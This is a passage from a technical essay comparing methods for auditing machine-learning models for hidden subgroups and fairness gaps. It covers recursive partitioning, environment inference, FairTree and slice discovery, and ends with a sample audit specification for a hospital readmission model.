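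The researchers also tried a mixture of experts, in which one neural network assigns each person a set of weights and several others, the experts, make the predictions. Only the weighting network receives the sensitive features. On the law school data, the best version had a mean squared error of 0.813 in the worst-off group, against 0.827 for the best competing method that met the researchers' fairness restrictions. An ordinary neural network with free access to the sensitive features had an error of 0.818, so much of the improvement may come from letting those features influence the predictions through the weights. The researchers measured these errors in groups they defined themselves, such as combinations of sensitive features, so the results don't show whether the learned groups were meaningful.

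Learned groups can also be unstable. *Regression-based heterogeneity analysis to identify overlapping subgroup structure in high-dimensional data* (2022) tests this on drug-response data by repeatedly removing a random 30% of the samples and searching for groups again. For one drug, the old and new groupings disagreed about whether two samples belonged together for 29% and 36% of pairs with two kinds of regression mixture, 38% with a mixture of experts, and 19% with the paper's proposed method. Two unrelated splits into equal halves would disagree on about 50% of pairs.

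Mixtures have one advantage for an audit, which is that statisticians can test whether there are any groups at all. *Addressing patient heterogeneity in disease predictive model development* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) derives such a test for mixtures of generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. It also estimates how many groups there are. Mixtures are a good choice when an auditor expects a few distinct, simple relations and has a lot of data.

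### Model-based recursive partitioning

Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik introduced model-based recursive partitioning in 2008. The procedure fits one model to everyone and tests whether its parameters are stable across the values of each recorded candidate feature. If they are not, it splits the data on the feature with the strongest evidence of instability, fits a separate model to each part, and repeats the process within each part. The result is a tree whose branches are simple rules.

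The test uses scores, which measure how much each person's data pull a parameter up or down. For the slope of a regression line, the score is proportional to the residual (outcome minus prediction) times X. Fitting the line makes the scores add up to zero over everyone. If the scores are mostly positive for people with one value of a feature and mostly negative for people with another, the slope differs between the two groups.

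Suppose the data in the 80/20 example also include a yes-or-no feature Z that coincides with the mechanism. The pooled slope is 0.6, so the average score is 0.4 in the majority and −1.6 in the minority. The test would easily detect this difference, and the procedure would split on Z.

Psychologists use a related method, Rasch trees, to find test questions whose relative difficulty differs between groups. In an example that Debelak reproduces, the tree separates women, men under 34 and men over 34, without anyone having to choose the age cutoff beforehand.

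The main limitation is that the procedure can split only on recorded features. Without Z, it finds nothing in the 80/20 example, because the average score is zero at every value of X. But a rule defines its groups, so an auditor can assign new people to them without knowing their outcomes. It would be the natural first choice for an audit where the recorded features plausibly identify the groups and the results must be easy to explain.

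### Environment inference

Environment inference looks for the split of the data into groups on which an existing model is most inconsistent. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) developed it in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* as the first half of a training method called EIIL. The second half trains a new model that relies only on relations that hold in every group.

The search multiplies all of the model's outputs by a number w and measures how quickly a group's loss would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If this derivative is zero, rescaling the predictions would not help that group. The algorithm keeps the model fixed and adjusts everyone's membership probabilities to maximize the size of the derivative.

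With squared error and the pooled model 0.6x, a person contributes −1.2x(y − 0.6x) to the derivative. This is −0.48x² for everyone in the majority and 1.92x² for everyone in the minority. The contributions cancel out over the whole population. The split that makes the derivative largest puts all negative contributions in one group and all positive ones in the other. Environment inference therefore recovers the two mechanisms exactly in this example, without fitting a separate model to each group.

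In classification, the same objective is much less useful for an audit. With a yes-or-no outcome and log loss, a person's contribution is negative if the model's prediction is right and positive if it is wrong. The best split therefore separates the model's correct predictions from its mistakes, giving an error rate of 0% in one group and 100% in the other. An auditor could get this result for any imperfect model, including one whose errors are purely random. The problem is easy to see in a simplified version that Creager and colleagues describe. Among people with similar predictions, it puts everyone with a positive outcome in one group and everyone with a negative outcome in the other.

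The groups can still be informative if the mistakes have a common cause. On Waterbirds, the image dataset in which most birds appear against their usual background, one group contained mostly birds on that background and the other mostly birds on the wrong one. These groups were very similar to those the IM algorithm found. Training with them raised accuracy in the worst-off group by 18% compared with standard training.

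The split depends on the model the auditor starts with. Creager and colleagues prove that it is ideal for their purpose if the model relies only on the misleading feature (such as the background), but they offer no such guarantee if the model relies on a mixture of misleading and valid features. This dependence is partly an advantage for an audit, since the auditor can start with the model under examination. The method suits cases where that model may be using a shortcut, provided the auditor then checks the gap on people whose outcomes did not determine their group.

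### Slices with large errors

Other methods, known as slice discovery, ignore the mechanism and search directly for groups on which a given model performs badly. SliceFinder looks for slices that people can describe with a few feature values, such as "men without a degree". According to Debelak, a slice must show a statistically significant difference of at least a minimum size, and its description must be as short as possible. One version of SliceFinder grows a decision tree. Another starts with single feature values and moves on to combinations, so its slices can overlap.

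The second version stops exploring a branch once it finds a slice with a large enough difference. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, object that this can miss important groups, because the error rate in a slice is a poor guide to the error rates in smaller slices inside it. They instead check every combination of feature values that covers enough people. The search takes about a dozen seconds even with 100,000 such combinations.

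They tried it on COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Overall, 9% of the defendants who did not reoffend had been predicted to be high-risk. Among men under 25 with more than three prior offenses, the figure was 68%. The researchers then divided the difference among the three features using Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. Age and prior offenses contributed about equally, and sex contributed little.

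SliceLine is a faster method of the same kind, but it only accepts categorical features. An auditor has to convert a feature such as age into bands first, and badly chosen bands can hide a group.

Searching for large errors does not necessarily find groups with different mechanisms. In the 80/20 example, the error rate of the recommendations is 20% at every value of X, so no slice based on X stands out. With squared error, the average loss at X = x is 0.64x², so the search would return people with unusually high or low values of X, 80% of whom still belong to the majority. Slicing is useful when the auditor wants to know where a particular model fails and will look for the cause separately.

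Some methods sort individual cases instead of searching for describable slices. *gLOP* (Rose and Lizotte, 2016) uses penalized regression to identify "predictive outliers", people whom a model fitted to the whole dataset predicts badly. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) follows a model's predictions through training. It labels a case easy if the model is consistently confident and right, hard if the model is confident and wrong, and ambiguous if the model stays uncertain. For new patients, whose outcomes are still unknown, it could identify the ambiguous cases but could not reliably tell hard ones from easy ones, because the two have similar inputs.

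### FairTree

FairTree, which Debelak presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, applies the tests used in recursive partitioning to the errors of a trained model. It does not need access to the model's internals, and it can use continuous features such as age without dividing them into bands.

Its main version uses a fluctuation test. To check whether errors depend on age, the auditor sorts the n people in the test data by age and calculates each person's residual R, here the prediction minus the outcome. The test then keeps a running total of how far the residuals are from their average R̄:

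W(t) = (1 / (σ̂ √n)) Σ_{i ≤ nt} (R_(i) − R̄).

Here t runs from 0 to 1, R_(i) is the residual of the i-th youngest person, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The total starts and ends at zero. If age is irrelevant, it varies randomly in between. If the model's predictions are too high for people under 25, the total climbs until age 25 and then falls. The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero, and a value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. The peak marks the age at which to split.

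A second test checks for differences in variance. After removing any difference in averages that the first test found, it keeps the same kind of running total for the squared residuals. From the two results, the auditor can tell whether predictions for a group are systematically too high or too low (bias), more scattered (variance), or both. FairTree then splits the data on the feature with the strongest evidence of a difference and repeats the tests in each part, correcting for the number of tests.

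According to Debelak, bias may call for changes to the training method, while a larger variance often means that the developer needs more or better data for that group. But a larger variance can also arise because the model uses the wrong slope for a group, as it does for the minority in the 80/20 example with the feature Z. The residuals in that example average zero in both groups, but their variance is 0.16 in the majority and 2.56 in the minority. FairTree would report a difference in variance, but more data of the same kind would not help. The auditor can detect the wrong slope by fitting a separate line to each group.

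Debelak compared the fluctuation test with SliceLine and with a permutation test, which randomly reshuffles group membership to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In the main simulation, two equally large groups differed in their average error, and only one of five yes-or-no features marked the groups. The table shows how often each method flagged any feature.

| Simulated data | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | SliceLine (tuned) |
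|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, no difference | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
| 500 cases, no difference | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 500 cases, difference of 0.2 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 cases, difference of 0.2 | 100% | 17.4% | 13.8% |

With its default settings, SliceLine never flagged anything in this simulation. Debelak therefore also ran it with a more sensitive threshold, which flagged something in 94% of the small datasets that contained no difference. These false alarms are not a defect in the algorithm, because SliceLine ranks slices and does not test for significance, but an auditor cannot treat a slice it returns as evidence of a problem.

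The permutation test's low power probably comes more from comparing squared errors than from the reshuffling. If the predictions for one group are off by 0.2 on average, the mean squared error rises by only 0.2² = 0.04, which is hard to detect when random errors already contribute 0.25. The fluctuation test uses the signed residuals, which shift by the full 0.2. In another simulation, where the groups differed only in variance, the permutation test detected a problem in 94% of runs and the fluctuation test in 86%, which supports this explanation.

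Small groups are harder to detect. With 500 cases and a difference of 0.25, the fluctuation test had a power of 91% when the minority had 100 members, but only 32% when it had 50.

Correlated features cause a different kind of mistake. In one simulation of automated essay scoring, the model gave unfairly low scores to essays on one topic. Boys and girls tended to choose different topics, but the model did not treat them differently when they wrote about the same one. The fluctuation test detected a problem in every run, but its precision, the share of detections that named the right feature, fell to 0.66. An auditor could easily have reported a gender bias when the problem was the topic. (The average scores of boys and girls would still have been off by different amounts, so a performance gap by gender would have been real.)

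Debelak also tested FairTree on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. He added a constant error to the predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone working more than 55 hours a week. FairTree found both faults and did not flag a randomly shuffled control feature. But the fluctuation test labeled each fault as both bias and variance, probably because even trivial differences are significant in such a large sample. When Debelak grouped ages into decades, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25, and SliceLine returned "male" and missed both faults.

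FairTree is a good choice for checking a finished model against a list of recorded features, especially when some of them are continuous. Like slicing, it finds differences in performance, so the auditor still has to work out whether the mechanism differs.

### Clustering the inputs

A third approach clusters people with similar inputs and compares the model's performance across the clusters. FairVIS, which Pastor and colleagues describe briefly, takes this approach. It calculates fairness measures for each cluster and describes the cluster by its most characteristic features.

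Hierarchical bias-aware clustering also uses the performance measure during the search. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the error rate, and the algorithm starts with everyone in one cluster. At each step, it takes a cluster in which the measure varies a lot and splits it in two with k-means or a similar method for categorical features. It keeps the split if one of the new clusters has a worse average than the old one, and stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. Auditors used this method to examine the checks on Dutch student grants.

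The performance measure determines which clusters to split and which splits to keep, but k-means draws the boundaries using only the inputs, so a boundary can divide a badly served group. In the 80/20 example, the algorithm would fail for the same reason as plain k-means. The method works best when the badly served people resemble one another. It needs no list of suspect groups and no sensitive features. It also doesn't need true outcomes if the measure is the share of people whom a system selects for a check.

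Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, also treat clusters of inputs as the relevant groups. They assume that the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way in every cluster, so the clusters can differ in error rates but not in mechanism.

Dai and colleagues' work is useful for deciding how to count errors when group membership is uncertain. One option is to count each person's error only in their most likely cluster. Another is to divide it among the clusters in proportion to the membership probabilities. If everyone has a 60% chance of belonging to cluster A and a 40% chance of belonging to B, the first option assigns all errors to A, so B drops out of the audit. The second gives B 40% of the weight. They also prove that a model can be well calibrated for every cluster even if the clusters overlap too much for anyone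 to identify them accurately.

### Searching over many overlapping groups

An audit can also start with sensitive features and check every group they define, alone or in combination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a simple example of why this is necessary. Suppose that race and sex are independent, with two equally common values each, and a model accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so auditing each feature separately finds no difference, although the model rejects every Black woman and every white man.

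With 18 yes-or-no features, there are already more than 260,000 combinations, and rules such as weighted sums of features define many more groups. The auditor has to limit the rules somehow. If any set of people counted as a group, every imperfect model would be unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, which is what happens with environment inference in classification. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of rules in advance. For each group, they multiply its share of the population, α, by the difference β between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and require that

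αβ ≤ γ

for every group in the class. This protects large groups much better than small ones. If γ is 0.01, the acceptance rate for a group with 10% of the population can differ by at most 10 percentage points, but a group with 1% of the population can differ by any amount.

Checking every group separately would take too long, so the auditor instead tries to predict the model's decisions from the sensitive features. Suppose the model accepts half of all applicants but 70% of a group that makes up 30% of the population, so that αβ = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Guessing "accepted" for the group's members and "rejected" for everyone else will be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Conversely, a rule that predicts decisions well reveals a group with an unusual acceptance rate. To audit false positives, the auditor does the same using only people whose actual outcome was negative.

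Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a rule is as hard as a well-known learning problem that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can solve on all data. By the same proof, any ordinary learning method that predicts the decisions on a particular dataset can also be used to audit that dataset.

They demonstrated this with data on 1,994 US communities and a model that predicts which ones have high rates of violent crime. They first trained it to have similar false positive rates in 36 groups, made by dividing the communities at the average of each of 18 features, most of them related to race. The differences were below 0.03. They then searched over all groups defined by a weighted sum of the 18 features. One group, with 67% of the communities, had a false positive rate 0.26 above the overall rate. It was roughly the places with many Black or Hispanic police officers, or few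 Asian ones. They found this group and measured its gap on the same data, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

This approach fits audits in which the law or the auditor's mandate already specifies which features matter, but not which combinations of them. It would miss the minority in the 80/20 example, because no sensitive feature in that example is related to the mechanism.

Sometimes an auditor has no dataset of past decisions and can only send queries to the company that runs the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how to choose these queries. It defines groups by the values of one protected feature and estimates the largest difference in average prediction between any two groups. The method picks informative comparisons between the model's predictions for people from different groups, and reports which input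 regions have the largest disparities. A modified version can tolerate some false answers from a company that wants to hide a disparity, as long as the company falsifies each answer with a probability below one half. Because the method never uses actual outcomes, it can't show whether the model's errors differ between groups or whether the groups have different mechanisms.

### The dispute over subgroup discovery

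Subgroup discovery is a long-standing field that searches for groups with simple descriptions. The IM algorithm's developers distinguish their work from it, saying that it assumes a single universal mechanism and suits applications that need simple rules. That description fits some methods in the field but not others.

Classical subgroup discovery looks for groups whose outcomes differ from those of the whole population, such as patients with an unusually high survival rate. Such a group can exist even when the same factors affect everyone in the same way. For example, younger patients survive more often even if age has the same effect on every patient. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) shows how a classical search can therefore miss groups in which the relation itself differs. In data on COVID-19 deaths from two New York City hospitals, a classical method found patients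 under 74 without certain heart and vascular diseases, whose death rate was low and differed little between men and women. The paper's method, DiffSub, searches for simple rules that describe groups in which two known populations have very different outcomes. It found a group of patients with diabetes in which men died much more often than women. The group's overall death rate was not unusually high, so a classical search would be unlikely to return it.

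Tree methods from medicine and economics also look for groups in which the relation between variables changes. *Ranking Biomarkers Through Mutual Information* (2016) describes methods that search clinical trial data for splits where the relation between treatment and outcome changes. Causal trees do something similar for other kinds of data. *Towards assessing agricultural land suitability with causal machine learning* (2022) used them on farmland in Flanders and found that the effect of crop rotation on plant growth depended most on minimum temperature.

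How well these trees work depends on the data. Xu and Vreeken hid a group with an unusually strong treatment effect in simulated data and checked whether each method could recover it. Classical subgroup discovery failed. A tree designed for randomized trials did very well on randomized data but struggled when people's features influenced who received the treatment. A tree designed for such data showed the opposite pattern. Both trees had trouble when membership in one of the two populations also changed people's features, as sex or ethnicity often does. DiffSub did best in all three settings.

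The claim about a universal mechanism is therefore wrong for these methods and for model-based recursive partitioning. But causal trees and DiffSub require the analyst to specify in advance which relation might change, such as the effect of a treatment or the difference between men and women. The IM algorithm and model-based recursive partitioning can search for a change in the relation between the outcome and all the inputs.

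The point about simple rules is stronger. A tree can find only groups that recorded features describe, while the IM algorithm can also use outcomes to separate people with identical inputs. This helps detect a hidden mechanism, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to say which future applicants the model will fail, because that requires a rule for group membership anyway.

### Choosing a method

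The best method depends mainly on whether the auditor wants to find different mechanisms or a particular model's failures, and on which data are available.

| Method | What it looks for | What it can miss | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of regressions | Hidden groups with different regression lines | Complex relations; groups whose lines are close together | A few simple relations and plenty of data |
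| Model-based recursive partitioning | Recorded features that mark a change in a model's parameters | Groups that no recorded feature describes | Different mechanisms are likely and the rules must be simple |
| Environment inference | The split on which a given model is most inconsistent | Shortcuts the model does not use; in classification, it may only sort right from wrong predictions | The model may rely on a misleading feature |
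| SliceFinder, SliceLine and exhaustive search | Combinations of feature values with large errors | Groups hidden by badly chosen bands; the cause of the errors | A quick search for a model's weak spots |
| FairTree | Features along which a model's errors change | Very small groups; which of several correlated features is responsible | A finished model, with continuous features and a need for significance tests |
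| Hierarchical bias-aware clustering | People with similar inputs and poor results | Groups spread across different inputs | No sensitive features and no suspected groups |
| Search over combinations of sensitive features | Large groups with unusual decisions or false positive rates | Small groups; groups unrelated to sensitive features | The relevant features are known, but not the combinations |
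| Active auditing | Differences in predictions between known groups | Differences in errors or mechanisms | The auditor can only query the model |

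## Choices to make before the search

After picking a method, an auditor still has to decide which models the search may use, how many groups to look for, and how to measure the gap between them. These choices can create or hide groups, so the auditor should make them before seeing any results. Most examples below use the IM algorithm, but other methods that look for different mechanisms involve similar choices.

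### The predictive family

A predictive family that is too simple can make the search find groups in data with a single mechanism, as in the earlier example of Y = |X|.

A theorem by Liu and colleagues on selection bias gives the size of this effect in one case. It is the full version of the approximate formula given earlier for linear models, in which a second input Z stands in for a curve f(S):

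Y = βS + f(S) + ε and Z = r · f(S) + σu.

Here ε is noise with variance σ_Y², u is noise with variance 1, and the curve is uncorrelated with S. The factors r and σ differ between hidden groups. With F = E[f(S)²], the predictive heterogeneity in squared-error units is approximately

F · (Var(r) · F + E[σ²]) / (E[r²] · F + E[σ²]).

If Z has almost no noise, this reduces to the earlier formula. Each term has its own meaning:

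- F measures misspecification, the part of the outcome that a straight line in S cannot reach.
- Var(r) measures how much the link between Z and the curve varies across groups. Dividing by E[r²] puts it on a scale from 0, for the same link everywhere, to 1, for links that cancel out on average.
- E[σ²] is the average noise in Z. It makes Z a worse substitute for the curve in every group, which raises the pooled model's error even if the groups do not differ.

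The whole expression is the pooled linear model's error, not counting the noise ε. Splitting people by their true groups still leaves an error of R = E[σ²F / (r²F + σ²)] because Z is noisy, so the gain from that split is the formula minus R. The true heterogeneity can differ from the formula by up to R or σ_Y², whichever is larger. (The published theorem halves this error bound but not the formula, which mixes two units.)

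| Link r | Noise variance in Z | F | Formula | Gain from the true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 80%, −1 for 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 for 80%, −1 for 20% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 for 80%, −1 for 20% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 1 for everyone | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

All the groups in this theorem have the same prediction mechanism. Y depends only on S and noise, so Z does not help predict Y for anyone who knows S and the shape of the curve. The groups differ only in their inputs, but the linear family makes this look like a difference in mechanism. If the family included the curve, splitting by the true groups would gain nothing.

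In a companion theorem, Z depends on f(S) + ε instead of f(S). Z then carries information about ε that no function of S can capture, and F + σ_Y² replaces F in the formula. These groups do have different mechanisms, and a more flexible family would not remove them.

An auditor can therefore repeat the search with a more flexible family, such as one that includes squares and products of the inputs. Groups that disappear probably reflected only a curved relationship. Groups are also suspect if they occupy neighboring ranges of one input and their fitted lines meet at the boundary, as happens when Y = |X| and the search splits people at zero. Statisticians know this problem from mixture models. *The Standardization of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Direct and Indirect Applications* (Brandt, Umbach and Kelava, 2015) distinguishes direct applications of these models, in which the components represent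 real subgroups, from indirect ones, in which they only approximate an irregular distribution.

A sensible default is to search with the same class of model as the one being audited. The search then finds people for whom a separate model of that class would do better, and the developer could build such a model. However, the search can miss patterns that the class cannot represent. It also cannot show whether a group stands out because its outcomes arise through a different mechanism or because the model omits a curved relationship.

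A much richer model family can cause the search to miss a problem. Suppose a recorded feature identifies the minority in the 80/20 example. A flexible pooled model would use that feature to predict well for everyone, so the search would find no heterogeneity, even though the linear model under audit predicts poorly for the minority. Flexible models can also produce spurious differences. Bi and colleagues report that in research on treatment effects, too much flexibility is usually a greater danger than too little.

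Running the search with both model classes is best, because groups that appear in both searches are more likely to have different mechanisms. Groups that appear only with the audited model's class may still get bad predictions, but a better pooled model could help them.

The family also determines how the search treats noise. In regression, the IM algorithm assumes the same fixed noise variance in every group. If two groups have the same regression line but different amounts of noise, the difference adds nothing to the score, even though the noisier group gets worse predictions. Regression mixtures can estimate a separate variance for each group, but researchers often force the variances to be equal to make the model easier to fit. Choi and Hong (2022), in *The Impact of Imposing Equality Constraints on Residual Variances Across Classes*, fitted both versions to 9,600 simulated datasets with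 two groups. When the true variances differed, forcing them to be equal led to substantial errors in the slopes and intercepts, especially for the group with the flatter slope. An auditor should let the variances differ unless there is a good reason to think they are equal.

### The number of groups

Allowing more groups never lowers the highest possible score, because a search with K + 1 groups can leave one of them empty. The auditor therefore cannot simply look for the K with the highest score. Liu and colleagues suggest two rules:

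- Increase K and watch the score. It tends to rise quickly until K reaches the true number of groups and slowly after that.
- Compare the fitted models. If two of them are nearly the same, K is probably too large and the search has cut one group in two. For linear models, the auditor can compare coefficients. For neural networks, the auditor can apply each group's model to the other groups and see how much the loss rises.

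In the 80/20 example, the score is 0 with one group and 0.64 with two or more. A search for three groups might return slopes of 1, 1 and −1, and the auditor would merge the first two groups.

When the researchers studied deaths among 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, they tried K from 2 to 6 and chose the value with the highest estimated score, which was 3. This departs slightly from their first rule. In theory, the score for K = 4 cannot be lower than the score for K = 3, so the result must come from a tie or an imperfect search. They also found that searches with a larger K ended with only three groups, which is better evidence for K = 3.

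The researchers tested the effect of choosing the wrong number of groups, K, in a simulation with four true groups. One input was a multiple of the outcome plus noise. The multiple was 3 for 8,000 people, and −1, −2 and −3 for three groups of 1,000 people each. The researchers used the learned groups to retrain a model and measured its error on new data from the −3 group. The error fell as K approached 4 and changed little after that. Even when K was too small, the retrained model did better than a model trained the ordinary way on pooled data.

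This simulation measured the benefit for training, but a wrong K causes different problems in an audit. If K is too small, the search may combine the three small groups, and their average error will hide the error of the worst group. If K is too large, each group has fewer people and the auditor makes more comparisons, so some groups will look bad by chance. I would still start with a K that is slightly too large, because an auditor can merge near-duplicate groups under a rule fixed in advance but cannot easily see that a group is a mixture.

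For mixtures of regressions, auditors can also use the test by Gao and colleagues mentioned earlier. Another option is AIC or BIC, which ROME allows for. Both scores reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. But a good fit does not prove that the groups are real. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out that researchers use the same fit statistics to count real subgroups and to count the components needed to approximate an oddly shaped distribution.

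### Which features to use

An audit can use a feature as an input to the prediction models, as a basis for assigning people to groups, or as a way to describe the groups afterwards. ROME separates the first two roles, and the user decides on legal, institutional and practical grounds which features have which role.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) kept the sensitive feature for the third role. They examined the risk score that a Dutch agency used to select students for checks on their grants. Their search used only the three features used to calculate the score: type of education, age, and distance to the parents' address. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background. The search did not use this information, so any match between the clusters and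 migration background was informative.

Leaving out sensitive features affects some methods more than others. A tree can no longer split on them, but the IM algorithm can still separate men from women if their slopes differ. A rule for assigning new people to those groups would then need sex, or a proxy for it, as an input.

The IM score also ignores one kind of difference completely. Suppose Y = X for men and Y = X + 2 for women, with equal numbers of each and the same distribution of X, which has a variance of 1. A pooled line without sex predicts X + 1, which is 1 too high for every man and 1 too low for every woman. Splitting by sex reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0. But the score does not count improvements that come from knowing each group's average outcome, which here also amount to 1, so the split gains nothing. This is the difference in intercepts that psychologists have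 long treated as a form of test bias. An auditor should therefore always check the usual named groups as well. (Legal limits on sensitive data, discussed later, may restrict this.)

When describing the groups, the auditor should allow for mistakes in assigning people to them. Suppose women make up 30% of one group and 70% of another, equally large group. If the search puts 20% of each group in the other one, the shares will appear to be 38% and 62%. *Association between Health Literacy and Subgroups of Health Risk Behaviors* uses a three-step method that fits the mixture, assigns people to groups, and then relates the groups to other features while correcting for assignment errors.

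### The membership rule

The IM algorithm and EM calculate group weights from each person's outcome, which is not yet known when a decision is made. A bank, for example, cannot use repayment to place a new loan applicant in a group.

Ghosh, Mazumdar and colleagues (2022) work out what this means for mixtures of regressions in *On Learning Mixture of Linear Regressions in the Non-Realizable Setting*. Their method assigns each person to the line closest to the actual outcome. A new person's outcome is unknown, so the method can only give a list of predictions, one from each line. In the 80/20 example, the list for someone with X = 2 is 2 and −2, and the inputs are not enough to tell which is right.

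To place new people, the auditor needs a membership rule, which assigns them to groups from their inputs alone. Some methods, such as trees and ROME, come with one. The clustering method in the Dutch audit originally had no such rule, so Holstege and colleagues assigned each new student to the cluster with the nearest center. For the IM algorithm, the auditor can fit a rule as follows:

1. Run the search on the discovery data, the part of the data set aside for finding groups, and keep everyone's weights.
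2. Train a classifier to predict these weights from the permitted features. A small decision tree is easy to explain, while logistic regression gives smoother probabilities.
3. Test the classifier on people from the discovery data who were not part of its training. It should predict their weights better than simply giving everyone the groups' overall shares.
4. Fix the rule and apply it to the audit data, a separate part of the data for measuring the gap.

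In the 80/20 example, the classifier would fail the third step because X contains no information about the mechanism. This finding would still be useful because it would suggest that the data contain different mechanisms but lack the features needed to tell them apart.

A weak rule makes the gap look smaller. If a share q of the people the rule places in the minority belong there, the mean squared error for everyone it places there is 0.16 + 2.4q under the pooled model. The error is 2.56 for a perfect rule, 1.36 if half of them belong there, and 0.64 (the overall average) if the rule is no better than chance.

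The auditor also has to choose whether to count errors by each person's most likely group (hard membership) or in proportion to their probability of belonging to each group (soft membership). Dai and colleagues show that soft membership gives better guarantees for small groups and holds up better when the groups' relative sizes change. But they assume a single mechanism for all groups, and this kind of audit tests that assumption.

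Suppose two equally common mechanisms have error rates of 10% and 30%. The rule gives half the people an 80% probability of having the first mechanism and the other half a 20% probability. These probabilities are accurate, and within each mechanism they are unrelated to the errors.

| Membership | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mechanism | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
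| Hard | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| Soft | 16.4% | 23.6% | 7.2 points |

Soft membership does worse here because its probabilities do not use the outcome, which contains information about both the mechanism and the error. Hard membership is therefore a better main choice when the rule uses only inputs. Adding soft membership is useful when a small group is not the most likely group for anyone.

The report should also make clear whom the gap describes. Bi and colleagues distinguish between the people a search selected, everyone a fixed rule would select, and the members of a hidden population group. With a fixed rule, the auditor measures the gap for everyone the rule would select, which may be smaller than the gap between the hidden groups.

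### The minimum group size

Without a minimum size, a search for the worst-off group can end with a handful of people for whom the model happened to be wrong. Liu and Cui describe a measure of stability that avoids this by taking the largest change in the mechanism across only those sub-populations that make up at least a share α₀ of the population.

The auditor can choose a reasonable minimum group size based on the precision needed. If the error rate in a group is about 20%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points when the group has 100 people in the audit data and 2.5 points when it has 1,000. The false negative rate is calculated only from people with a positive outcome, so if 10% of a group has a positive outcome, 1,000 members provide only 100 relevant cases.

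The method may need more people than this. Choi and Hong cite earlier simulations in which regression mixtures became unreliable below 1,000 cases in total, unless the groups were very different. In their own simulations, up to 3% of runs with 300 cases failed to produce a solution.

Holstege and colleagues chose the minimum group size by trying 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and taking the value that gave the best-separated clusters, measured by the variation between clusters relative to the variation within them. This is a reasonable way to get clear clusters, but it doesn't show how small a group can be and still matter. They ran the search on about 172,000 students, so even the lowest value excluded any group with less than 3% of them.

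The IM algorithm sets no minimum group size, so the auditor has to add up the weights in each group after the search. The report should list groups below the minimum as too small to assess. A high minimum protects against false alarms, but the audit then cannot show that the model treats small minorities fairly.

### The performance measure

The same predictions can show a large gap between groups or none, depending on the measure. Suppose a model flags people for a fraud check, and two groups each have 1,000 members, 200 of whom committed fraud.

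| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases the model missed | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Honest people the model flagged | 40 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 25% |
| Error rate | 6% | 22% |

The groups have the same false negative rate, but their error rates differ by 16 percentage points. Honest people in group B are five times as likely to face a check. The false positive rate is the best measure here if the main concern is the burden on honest people. In screening for a treatable cancer, the false negative rate would usually matter more.

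The choice of measure can also change which model looks better in practice. On the law school data, the best version of ROME had a slightly lower mean squared error in the worst-off group than an ordinary neural network, but its lowest group R² was slightly worse (0.118 against 0.123). R² compares the error with the spread of outcomes within a group, so the group with the highest error may not be the one with the lowest R².

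Sometimes the data limit which measure can be used. In the Dutch audit, the researchers had risk scores for almost 299,000 students but knew whether the grant was justified only for the 3,179 whom the agency had reviewed. They therefore compared the share of students whom the score classified as high-risk. This measure cannot show whether the score was more accurate for some students than for others.

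### An audit specification

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows why the auditor should make these choices in advance. In a case study on predicting public health care coverage, the same model got vastly different fairness scores depending only on how it was evaluated. A developer could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair, and an auditor who tries many versions of the evaluation could make a fair model look discriminatory.

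The table shows an example one-page specification for a hospital model that predicts which patients will need to return within 30 days. I assumed 100,000 discharges, of which 15% led to a return. If a group has 300 returning patients and a false negative rate of about 30%, the margin of error on that rate is about 5 percentage points. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Choice | Example entry |
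|---|---|
| Model and decision | Current version of the model; flagged patients get a follow-up call |
| Outcome | Unplanned return within 30 days of discharge |
| Main performance measure | False negative rate: the share of returning patients the model did not flag |
| Secondary measure | False positive rate |
| Smallest gap that matters | 10 percentage points between a group and everyone else |
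| Predictive family | Logistic regression, like the audited model; repeat with squares and products of the inputs |
| Search | IM algorithm with 20 random starts for each K from 1 to 6; keep the best score for each K |
| Number of groups | Stop when another group raises the score by less than 5%; merge two groups if exchanging their models raises the loss by less than 2% |
| Model inputs | Age, diagnoses, test results and earlier admissions |
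| Features for membership | The same inputs, with nothing recorded after discharge |
| Features for description only | Sex, ethnicity, language and neighborhood |
| Membership rule | Hard assignment by a decision tree with at most eight end points |
| If the rule fails | Report the heterogeneity score and state that the inputs do not identify the groups |
| Minimum group size | 300 returning patients in the audit data |
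| Data | Half for discovery and half for the audit, with all of a patient's discharges in the same half |
| Named groups | Report the same measures by sex, ethnicity and age |
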